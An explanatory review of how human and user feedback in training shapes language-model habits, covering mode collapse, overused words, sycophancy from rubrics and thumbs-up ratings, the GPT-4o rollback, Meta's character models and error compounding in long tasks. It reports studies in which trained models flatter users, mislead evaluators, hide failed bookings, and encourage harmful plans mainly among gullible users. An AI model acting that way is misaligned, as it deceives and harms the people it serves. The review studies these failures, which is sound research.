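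This result is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Equally correct responses can still differ in quality, and a clear, well-organised one may be both more probable under a base model and more helpful. Part of α would then reflect good writing rather than a preference for familiar text. Also, Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole response. If raters respond to the per-token average, the exponent for a 100-token joke in the example would be about 1.01 instead of 2.14.

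Zhang and colleagues also found that models can still produce much of the variety missing from their usual responses. When they asked for several responses with their probabilities, the creative writing was 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as when they asked directly. This technique is useful, but its success doesn't identify what caused the loss, since a model that had lost variety for another reason might respond the same way.

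Evidence from individual training stages is mixed. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it, as a preference-based explanation would predict. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), summarising other experiments, reports that some model families lose most of their variety during supervised fine-tuning, before preference training begins. It also reports that some tuned models are more varied than their target, so a loss of variety isn't inevitable. One dataset provides good correlational evidence that raters prefer typical text, but the role of that preference in mode collapse is still inferred.

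A model may repeat a story element because it was common in the training data, even if raters had no preference for it. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's stock story, which features a lighthouse and a character named Elias, to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

### "Delve" and other overused words

Soon after ChatGPT's release, readers noticed that words such as "delve" and "intricate" had become much more common in scientific writing. Commentators suggested that the raters who judged the models' answers liked these words. Juzek and Ward tested this in two steps.

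They first gave the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 to two versions of Llama 3.2, the base model and the finished Instruct model, and compared the words in their continuations. The Instruct model used the verb "underscore" 125 times per million words, compared with 4 for the base model. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51 per million, though the 0.6 reflects only one or two occurrences. The Instruct model used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and 813 of them were also more common in its continuations than in the real second halves of the abstracts.

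This shows that the words became more common between the two versions. Preference optimisation may be the cause, but the Instruct model had also gone through supervised fine-tuning. Juzek and Ward consider fine-tuning an unlikely source of overused words, but the comparison alone cannot rule it out.

They then built 30 pairs of abstracts with similar content and length, one containing many of the suspect words and the other few. They recruited 400 participants in the Global South, because companies often hire raters there, and about 90% of the participants were in Africa. Excluding careless participants left 4,039 ratings. Participants chose the version with more of the suspect words 52.4% of the time.

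Juzek and Ward describe this preference as highly significant, but their evidence is weaker than that suggests. Their main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each participant contributed up to 20 of them. They also report a regression that allows for differences between participants and between items, but its z-value of 33 tests whether the share differs from zero, when the relevant comparison is with 50%. With the same standard error, the z-value against 50% is about 1.5, below the usual threshold for significance.

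Even if the preference is real, it seems too small to explain the whole increase. A 52.4% preference implies a reward gap of about 0.1, which at β = 4 multiplies the odds of the favoured version by about 1.5. "Underscore" rose 29-fold, which would require a β of about 35 at the measured gap. This comparison is crude because the participants judged whole abstracts, not single words. Repeated rounds of training could amplify a small preference, and actual raters in a hurry might rely on impressive vocabulary more than the participants did.

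Participants chose the word-rich version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Yet "nuanced" had the largest increase in the Llama comparison. The experiment did not directly test "delve", because Juzek and Ward removed every abstract that contained any of the 21 best-known AI words, including "delve".

The same researchers had tested "delve" with 201 participants in India in an earlier study, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024). Their later paper says those readers tended to dislike text containing the word. But "delve" was already notorious by then, so the result doesn't show how raters reacted to it before ChatGPT was released. The link between rater preference and "delve", the most famous example, is therefore a conjecture.

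### Automated judges

When a language model judges responses, the developer's instructions replace a rater's taste. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether well-meant instructions can reward unwarranted agreement. They asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for 20 values, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Some rubrics equated the value with agreement. The social harmony rubric favoured responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

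Each value also had a rubric that stressed its opposite. The researchers trained a separate copy of the 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2 on each of the 40 rubrics. For each prompt, the model wrote eight responses, a judge model scored them from 1 to 5, and training made the responses that scored above the group's average more likely. After 1,000 steps, the researchers tested every copy on 3,328 user messages, using a different grader and prompt.

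The models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time on average, compared with 36.93% for the paired models, a gap of 2.95 percentage points. All 20 pairs differed in the same direction. The average gap was 0.34 points at step 10 and was still growing when training stopped. A model trained with a value-neutral judge agreed inappropriately 37.89% of the time, so about a third of the gap came from the opposing rubrics, many of which explicitly rewarded correcting the user.

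To produce this effect, the researchers screened 3,602 candidate values for ones likely to make a judge favour sycophantic responses, and drew the final 20 from those that scored highest. When they repeated the experiment with 20 values picked at random, the gap was positive for some and negative for others. For example, "clinical precision" reduced inappropriate agreement. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often real rubrics cause sycophancy, but it shows that a rubric's wording alone can make a model more agreeable, even when no human rater has preferred agreement.

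### From a bias in the data to a habit in the model

Unlike the rubric experiment, which changed the reward and measured the resulting models, the Meta analysis of human preferences graded existing choices. It trained no model on them, so it doesn't show which features of the winning responses a reward model would learn.

Training with a biased reward model may not make the behaviour it favours more common. Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses from an earlier model. As the number of responses grew, the selected ones became less likely to repeat a user's mistake about who had written a poem. But this kind of mistake became more common during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. Both cases used the same reward model, but the starting models, prompts and optimisation methods differed. The covariance theorem allows for this,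 because the direction of change depends on which responses the starting model tends to give.

A bias may also leave in place a habit it didn't create. Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to agree with the 266 misconceptions, then used the Claude 2 reward model to select the best of 4,096 responses. This made sycophantic responses less common overall. On the hardest misconceptions, though, about 75% of the selected responses were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% when the researchers used an ideal judge that always preferred truthful responses. Sycophancy in a final model therefore doesn't show that the reward created it, since here the reward removed only some of the sycophancy that was already there.

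To show that a preference in the comparisons caused a habit, a researcher would need to train the same starting model twice, once on the original comparisons and once on a version with that preference balanced out. The difference between the two models would measure how much the preference contributed to the habit. Whatever remained of the habit in the second model would have to come from another source, such as pre-training or supervised fine-tuning.

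## Training on feedback from people using the product

People who use a chat assistant for their own purposes leave patchier feedback, in ratings and follow-up messages, than the raters in the last section, who compared responses because a developer or a model-ranking website asked them to. Several developers and research groups have trained models on this feedback. Some of the models improved, but at least two commercial releases went wrong even though some of the developer's own measurements looked good.

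### Turning reactions into a reward

The Bradley–Terry formula needs a choice between two responses to the same prompt, but a thumbs-up applies to a single response. One solution is to train a model that predicts reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) explains how Meta did this for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained a separate classifier for each kind of reaction, using conversations in which it knew what the user did next. One classifier estimates the probability that the user will give a response a thumbs-up, and another estimates the probability that the user will write again within ten minutes. Others cover "love" emojis, thumbs-down reactions and written comments. A classifier can score any response, even one that no user has read, so its estimate can serve as a reward.

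Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) does not use the classifier. It takes single responses labelled good or bad and adjusts the language model to make the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely.

A user's next message often contains more information than a rating. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. Only 1.25% of the messages expressed praise or satisfaction. In 26.5%, the user tried again and added a correction, a clarification or some other hint about what was missing.

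WildChat's users got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs. In commercial products, the exchange is less explicit. OpenAI says in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT to teach its models how to apply its principles. Meta samples training material from millions of real conversations with its characters, and Nie and colleagues describe automatic filters meant to remove unsafe content and anything that identifies a person.

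### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing its update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. After monitoring it over the weekend, the company began the rollback described earlier.

OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. On 2 May, it gave a more detailed account. The update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the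 user ratings probably amplified the shift.

Changes that look harmless separately can be harmful together, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the primary reward scores corrections 0.5 above agreement, and each of two new signals scores agreement 0.3 above corrections. Adding one new signal reduces the lead of corrections to 0.2, and adding both puts agreement ahead by 0.1. If the starting model agrees with false claims 20% of the time and β is 2, the formula for the trained model gives a rate of 8% under the primary reward alone, 14% with one new signal and 23% with both. A developer who tested each signal separately would see less sycophancy than in the starting model and miss the increase that the two signals cause together.

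We don't know how closely this resembles what happened. In its account, OpenAI gives no weights for its reward signals and doesn't explain how a change to memory or fresher data would weaken a reward. It also doesn't report repeating the training without the thumbs reward, which would directly measure that reward's contribution. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". The popular story that thumbs-up buttons made ChatGPT a flatterer is therefore more definite than the company's own explanation. It is still plausible, since voters on Chatbot Arena also showed a modest preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite similar work by Cheng and colleagues, who found more social sycophancy in the preferred responses of four datasets, though the differences were small.

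The decision to release the update is better documented than the cause of the sycophancy. OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small share of users who received the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before release felt its behaviour was slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its pre-release tests measured it. The company gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

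The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because it shared the bias of the ratings used in training. If users rate agreement highly, training on their ratings makes the model more agreeable, and users in a test will then tend to approve of the result. Directly testing how often the model endorses false claims would have avoided this weakness. After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and would block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good.

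### Fifteen versions of Meta's characters

Meta's project is a useful comparison because it ran for much longer and the company published its measurements. Starting from Llama 3.1, Nie and colleagues trained 15 versions of their model, the last eight after the public launch in July 2024. Their stated goal was engagement. They tested each new version against the current one for seven days on randomly assigned users, measuring "breadth" (how regularly people used the characters) and "depth" (how much the people who used them engaged). Seven of the eight versions released after launch improved engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

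The main reward came from trained annotators rather than users. The annotators ranked alternative responses by how engaging they were, and Meta trained reward models on those rankings. The conversations came from both internal testers and the public. Before a release, the team used the reward models to compare the new version's responses with the old version's, and reported the share of prompts on which the new version won.

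Version 12 won 70.7% of these comparisons on conversations from the public, well above the usual 50–65%, but only 43.7% on internal conversations. When real users tried it, engagement breadth rose by just 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had overfitted the reward model, pushing the characters towards responses to which it gave high but unreliable scores. This resembles the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured.

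Meta's team then treated a win rate above 65% as a warning sign and aimed for about 60%. Versions 13 to 15 did better, and version 14 raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%. But three successes are weak evidence for the exact threshold, because the team changed other things at the same time. For example, after emoji use jumped in versions 11 and 12, the team gave annotators new instructions and changed the mix of data.

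The A/B test revealed the problem with version 12 because people used it less, so it would have missed a habit that made people chat more, as flattery might. The share of responses with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60% over the 15 versions. Nie and colleagues describe this as an improvement, and it may well be one in a product built for entertainment. But none of the response measures they list tracks whether a character agrees with a user who is wrong, so rising engagement doesn't show whether the characters became more sycophantic.

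The project also produced some evidence about where smaller habits come from. To reduce emoji use, the team removed all emojis from responses before the reward model scored them. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues attribute the rise to models imitating the style of earlier turns in the conversation, which training can amplify. Another possible explanation is that responses with emojis also tend to be warmer or livelier, and the reward model could still detect those qualities in the remaining text.

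The characters also overused stock phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown". The team wrote a program that removed many of these phrases from the fine-tuning examples and from the conversations used as prompts in reinforcement learning, which cut their use in live traffic by 60%. At least part of the habit therefore came from text the model imitated, but the team cleaned both sources at once and so cannot tell which mattered more.

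### Why a thumbs-up makes a poor reward

In a small study, Meta's classifiers for thumbs-up and for continued conversation largely agreed with the annotator-based reward model about which versions were better. Nie and colleagues still decided, for four reasons, not to use them as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

- Users often skip the thumbs-up when a character asks a clarifying question, then give one to the concrete answer that follows. A classifier trained on these ratings favours long answers over clarifying questions, even where the question was the right response.
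- Users tend to press thumbs-up as a conversation ends, when the character is thanking them or wishing them good night. The classifier comes to favour flattery and pleasantries, which Nie and colleagues connect to the sycophancy in ChatGPT.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings differs between uses of the product, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A classifier can predict ratings by recognising the kind of conversation, without judging the response at all.
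- A user who was already pleased a few turns ago is more likely to rate the next response well. The classifier relies too heavily on that earlier mood.

Delayed ratings and friendly endings favour particular kinds of response, so they can create a habit directly. The uneven ratios and the leftover mood depend instead on what came before the response. In the exact solution described earlier, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes nothing, so these two biases should mainly make the classifier a poor measure of quality. They could still create a habit if a response can make the conversation resemble those users rate highly, for example by being affectionate.

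Nie and colleagues also mention the failure of version 12 when they explain this decision. But their description of that failure is about the reward model overfitting to public conversations and doesn't mention training on thumbs-up predictions, so it is unclear how much user reactions contributed. They still use the classifiers for thumbs-up and continued conversation, but only to help choose which generated responses to include in the fine-tuning data.

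### When a few users reward harmful behaviour

OpenAI and Meta both relied on averages across large numbers of users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues investigated what a model might learn from a small minority of users whose approval is easy to win by harmful means. They started with an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 that Meta had already trained to be safe. The model chatted with other language models, which played the users and gave positive or negative feedback. The researchers trained the model on this feedback with KTO, then repeated the process with the updated model.

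They built four situations in which the simulated users would reward bad behaviour.

| Situation | What won approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Support for the urge | Encourage it |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Hearing nothing about the error | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
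| A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after trying it | Leave out the risks |
| A user asks a loaded political question | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model behaved well in nearly all of these conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training went on. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion weights.

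Not every user in the therapy-style chats would realistically reward encouragement of a harmful urge, so the researchers repeated the experiment with only 2% of users doing so. Each conversation came with a short background description, which for these 2% implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged their harmful plans and gave the other 98% appropriate advice. In further tests, the model could pick out the susceptible users even without being told that they were gullible.

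This outcome would be expected from the reward alone, because the preferences of the 98% don't affect how the model is rewarded for its behavior with the other 2%. Training could instead have produced the same tendency with all users, since the model uses the same weights for every prompt, but even this fairly small model learned to treat the two groups differently within a few rounds.

Standard tests can miss a habit like this. Williams and colleagues tested their models for sycophancy and toxicity, and found that scores often stayed the same even after training in which every user rewarded bad behaviour. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently from the original model. Those tests contain few of the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour.

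The researchers tried two remedies, with mixed results. They first mixed safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the model remained nearly as harmful in therapy-style chats, though its scores on the standard tests improved. They also used GPT-4o-mini to screen the conversations and discard those it judged harmful, which reduced the harm in some situations. In the booking conversations, this stopped the model from lying about bookings, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to notice.

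Training also changed the model's reasoning. The researchers had not used reasoning traces in training, but afterwards they asked the model to think in a private scratchpad before replying. It nearly always justified its harmful advice as being good for the user, sometimes by misreading the situation. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They based the finding on reading examples rather than counting them, and a written trace may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Still, the finding suggests that rewarding only a model's final replies can also give it new reasoning habits.

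Because its users were simulated, the experiment is limited evidence about real products. Llama 3 or GPT-4o-mini played each user according to the researchers' instructions, and Williams and colleagues describe the feedback in the advice situation as unrealistic. Real users who would reward harmful encouragement may be rarer than 2%, less consistent, or harder to recognise from what they write. The experiment shows that ordinary training on feedback can produce this kind of targeting, but not how often it does. A concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, which the paper cites, used real people and found that RLHF could teach models to mislead human evaluators into giving incorrect feedback on factual and coding questions. Those evaluators were external annotators rather than users, so the model had no personal details to exploit.

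### Learning from what users write

A written correction avoids several of the problems with a thumbs-up. A comment such as "Could you add some figures?" identifies what was wrong with a response, and there is no obvious reason why training on it would make a model more flattering. Users also write such comments far more often than they write praise.

Jin and colleagues turned these comments into preference data. When a user asked for a change, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model used the comment to rewrite its earlier response. The researchers discarded any rewrite that an existing reward model scored below the original, and used DPO to train the model to prefer the remaining rewrites to the originals. They also gave the model a short summary of each user's preferences, based on that person's earlier conversations.

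To test the result, they asked OpenAI's o3 model to compare responses with ChatGPT's original ones. With preference summaries in the prompt, the win rate rose from 31.3% before training to 54.9% after. In a small study with ten human participants, the trained model beat the original 72.6% of the time.

The users' comments account for only part of this gain. A control model trained on fresh responses written without the comments reached 47.3%, achieving about two thirds of the improvement. When Jin and colleagues skipped the reward model's quality filtering, the gain shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5. The comments helped generate better responses, but the reward model selected which ones to keep, so the result also depends on which responses it scores highly.

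The same approach improved reasoning, raising average accuracy on four mathematical and scientific tests from 26.5% to 31.8% after the model practised revising faulty solutions. The users were simulated, and they identified the faulty step using annotations that people had made for another project. Real users misidentify errors more often, so their feedback would probably produce a smaller gain.

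Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, removed both the rewriting and the separate reward model. They run the same language model over a response twice, once as it was and once with the user's next message added to the prompt. For each token of the response, they calculate

signal = log(probability with the next message ÷ probability without it)

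Training makes tokens with a positive signal more likely and those with a negative signal less likely. In one example, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet, gets "YES, water is wet", and objects that they wanted only YES or NO. Given the objection, the model assigns the extra words a much lower probability, so training discourages them. If the user changes the subject instead, the probabilities with and without the user's reply are nearly equal, and the model learns almost nothing.

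Researchers trained four models on 14,000 WildChat conversations that contained signs of user feedback. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the responses, Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3% to 51.9% and the smaller Qwen3-4B from 37.9% to 46.1%. Qwen3-4B's score on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell slightly, from 9.0% to 7.8%. Two checkpoints of Olmo 3 improved by about one point each. Even training on a random sample of conversations, not selected for useful feedback, raised Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score to 50.7%, with a small loss on the hard prompts.

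These methods could still teach a model to give way to users. Suppose a user wrongly replies, "No, the answer is 42." If the model tends to back down when challenged, its rewritten response will say 42, and it will assign lower probability to the correct tokens in its original response after seeing the objection. The filter used by Jin and colleagues might reject the false rewrite. The method of Kleine Buening and colleagues has no such filter, so backing down in a conversation would change the model's weights. They prove that, under idealised assumptions, their method maximises the reward of the user in the conversation, which includes agreement if the user likes being agreed with.

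Neither paper's main tests measure whether the trained model gives in more often to users who are wrong. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that training on follow-up messages could reward misleading responses, and that their method cannot by itself tell benign feedback from attempts to manipulate the model. Their experiments also show that a model can adapt quickly. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, a judge preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's more than 85% of the time. When the simulated user's preferences reversed, the model soon adapted to the new ones.

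Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) are more cautious about such data in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They studied WildChat and a second public collection, LMSYS, whose users were mostly trying out and ranking models. In both collections, messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When the researchers read these messages, they found that users often praised a model for answering an inappropriate request. Some LMSYS users used praise to encourage the model while attempting a "jailbreak", which means getting a model to ignore its safety training. A developer who trained on praise alone would therefore reward some of the behaviour that safety training is meant to prevent.

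Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of complaints helps in training. They had GPT-4o-mini write new responses to requests that had drawn a complaint, giving it either the request and the complaint or the request alone, and fine-tuned two older models on these responses. For one of them, Vicuna-7B, including complaints from WildChat raised the score on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, from 6.38 to 6.86. But it lowered the score on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, from 27.97 to 23.38, below the model's score of 26.0 before this fine-tuning. Training with KTO on only positive and negative labels also gave mixed results.

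One explanation they suggest is that learning from complaints teaches a model to guess at unspoken wishes, which helps when a request is vague but hurts when the instructions are already clear. Another possible explanation is noisy data. On fully annotated conversations, their automatic method found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

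The favourable and unfavourable results may be compatible. Jin and colleagues filtered heavily, and Kleine Buening and colleagues used a signal that weakens when a message is irrelevant, whereas Liu and colleagues trained on every rewritten response to a flagged complaint. The three groups also used different models and tests. Users' messages can improve a model, but how much they help depends on how the developer separates the useful ones from the rest.

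### A user profile can have a similar effect without training

The methods above all change the weights, but a product can also become more agreeable because it has information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this by giving 14 models messages designed to invite agreement with a claim, each written to suit one of 953 fictional people. They varied the text that came before each message while keeping the message and the weights the same.

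Placing a matching user profile directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Earlier conversations also raised it, whether they were with the same fictional person or a different one, so the personal details don't have to match the user. A long passage of general analytical text slightly reduced it, so extra length doesn't explain the effect. A conversational, personal context seems to be enough to make models somewhat more agreeable. The same paper cites Jain and colleagues, who also found more sycophancy when models could see a user's profile or earlier conversations.

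The increase from a matching profile is more than twice the 2.95-point gap in the same team's rubric experiment. But the two figures come from different models and different comparisons, so we can't use them to tell which cause has the larger effect.

Stored profiles and training on feedback may also reinforce each other. The model in the 2% experiment relied on a description of the user to decide whom to encourage, and a memory feature supplies such descriptions. Williams and colleagues suggest that users could even train a model, perhaps unintentionally, to behave harmfully only when their own profile is present. A developer could test for this by giving each new version the same questions with and without a range of profiles, and checking whether the profiles change its answers more than they changed the previous version's.

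## Errors that build up within one task or conversation

A user profile affects a model's reply because it is part of the model's input. That input also includes everything the model has already written in the conversation, including its mistakes. Some researchers argue that these mistakes must pile up until any long enough task fails.

### The compounding argument

The argument rests on three premises: every step succeeds with the same probability p, the outcome of one step does not affect the next, and the model never repairs an error. A task of H steps then succeeds only if all H steps do, so

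probability of success = p^H

If a model must get every step of a task right, and has an independent probability p of doing so at each step, it completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time when p is 0.99 and about 90% of the time when p is 0.999. For any p below 1, its chance of completing the task falls towards zero as the task gets longer.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has made the best-known version of this argument, which counts every token as a step. In his slides (LeCun (2024)), he writes that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed". "Auto-regressive" means that each token a model produces becomes part of its input for the next. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. LeCun calls this "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In a later version of the slides (LeCun (2025)),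 he adds that the formula assumes independent errors. In an interview, he called independence "a very strong assumption" but still described the drift as exponential (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

A model's chance of completing H steps without error is p^H, where p is its accuracy per step. Setting this to 0.5 gives the length at which the model succeeds half the time, H = ln(0.5)/ln(p). This is about 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999, so a gain of 0.9 percentage points makes the task ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses the formula to argue that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model completes. Under this formula, a model with p below 1 eventually fails, but H grows without limit as p approaches 1.

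Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that with a 1% error rate per token, a model would have an even chance of being right after about 70 tokens. With a 0.1% error rate, it would have the same chance after about 700. But models often solve problems with reasoning traces thousands of tokens long. If half of a model's 10,000-token solutions are correct, the same calculation implies about 7 fatal errors per 100,000 tokens. The rate may be this low because the model makes very few mistakes, or because it makes many and recovers from most of them.

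Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reply to LeCun that some tokens are much riskier than others. They separate k key tokens, which depend on distant context or on knowledge, from the rest, which grammar and the nearby text largely determine. Their formula is

probability of success ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

Fang and colleagues found that about 9% of the tokens in natural text depended meaningfully on distant context. Suppose a 1,000-token answer has 90 such tokens, and the model gets each of them wrong 1% of the time but always gets the others right. The answer is then correct about 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every token had a 1% error rate.

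This makes the decline slower, but it may still be exponential, because k grows in proportion to n if 9% of tokens are key tokens in texts of every length. The argument by Arbuzov and colleagues requires k to grow more slowly than the text, or to stop growing, which they present as a hypothesis. Part of their evidence is a system that compresses away 99% of the context and loses less than 1.5% in accuracy. But that result is about how much text a model needs to read, and a long proof or program may require new decisions throughout. They acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates on the same benchmark.

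### Do early mistakes cause later ones?

Sinha and colleagues tested the independence premise using a task with easy steps, so that failures would come mainly from its length. They gave each model a dictionary that paired 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total without showing any working. If "doubt" is −64 and the total was 57, the right answer is −7. The researchers marked a turn correct if the model had updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so that one slip would not count as an error in every later turn.

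The tests covered Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the share of conversations without a mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, this would have taken 69 turns, but accuracy fell as the conversations went on.

The decline could have come from the growing length of the text or from the errors in it. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a set containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than on the first turn even when the history had no errors, which they attribute to length. It fell further as the share of errors rose, so self-conditioning, in which earlier errors make the model more likely to err, was also part of the cause.

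Larger models coped better with length. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, all with more than 200 billion weights, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors, but their accuracy fell as the researchers planted more errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this drop comes from the same ability that lets a model learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. A model that is better at continuing patterns may also be more likely to continue a pattern of mistakes.

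Thinking models, which have learned to write a reasoning trace before each answer, did not show the effect. The accuracy of Qwen3's thinking versions at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. It may also help that the software deletes each trace after its turn, so the model thinks about the next turn afresh. The traces the researchers inspected did not refer to earlier answers. Prompting Gemma 3 models to think step by step did not remove the effect, but showing a model only its most recent turns reduced it. That remedy suits this task because each total depends only on the previous total and the new word.

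Writing out their working also let models do much longer calculations within a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably handle more than six words at once. With thinking, GPT-5 handled 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Under the compounding formula, 80% accuracy over 2,176 steps corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps.

Adding numbers from a list is an artificial task, so Sinha and colleagues also examined annotated failures from three tests of agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. They estimated that about 20% of failures in GAIA, 33% in WebShop and 48% in ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. This evidence is weaker because the researchers had to judge from the records whether one mistake had led to another.

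### Wrong solutions and wrong turns

Thinking protects a model less when the context contains a plausible but failed solution to a hard problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on problems that strong open-weight models sometimes, but not always, solved. They put one or two incorrect solutions in the prompt and told the model to check each before writing its own. The table gives accuracy on 13 problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

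| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 82.7% |
| Nemotron-32B | 78.4% | 61.5% | 51.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% |

The two commercial models had small, inconsistent losses in accuracy. On the 2024 problems, one wrong draft lowered GPT-5's accuracy by less than a point and did not change Gemini 3 Pro's. The open-weight models lost far more on both problem sets.

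Cheng and colleagues also found that the drafts influenced the structure of the new solutions. They used the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24, because a program can represent each solution as a tree and measure how much two trees differ. Models wrote solutions closer to a wrong draft when they had read it than when they had not. Accuracy dropped on most tests even when the prompt said the draft was wrong.

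This may explain why the thinking models did so much better in the running-total experiment. Their context contained wrong totals but no reasoning to imitate, and the next step was always obvious. By contrast, a failed solution to a competition problem suggests an approach, which a model can still follow even if it rejects the solution's answer.

*Pigeonholing* (2026) reports a similar effect on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. More than 75% of the wrong answers from seven open-weight models repeated a mistake that the user or the model had already made in the conversation. A model picking at random among three wrong options would match a particular one only a third of the time. Models also became more confident after seeing an answer, even a wrong one.

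This makes sycophancy harder to interpret. A model that repeats a user's mistake may be deferring to the user, or it may be reusing an answer because it is already in the text. To estimate how much each contributes, a researcher could present the same wrong answer as the user's in one conversation and as the model's own in another. Only the difference in how often the model repeats the answer would be evidence of deference to the user.

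### Can a model repair its errors?

Miranda describes an alternative to the no-repair premise, in which a model that goes off track has some chance of returning at each later step. If the chance of going off track is 1% per step and the chance of returning is 10%, the model will be on track about 91% of the time in the long run. The chance of ending on track therefore does not fall towards zero as tasks get longer. Miranda proposes testing whether this alternative fits real success rates better than the compounding formula, using systems in which a program checks the output.

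Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) report in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, that self-correction does not reliably improve reasoning without outside evidence. Sinha and colleagues asked models to re-check the running total in every turn. This helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context and their accuracy later collapsed. Qwen3's thinking models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

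Repeated revision can make answers worse. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B revise its own solution several times, each time with the previous attempt in its context, and its average accuracy gradually fell. Accuracy rose when the model instead made separate attempts and the researchers took the most common answer.

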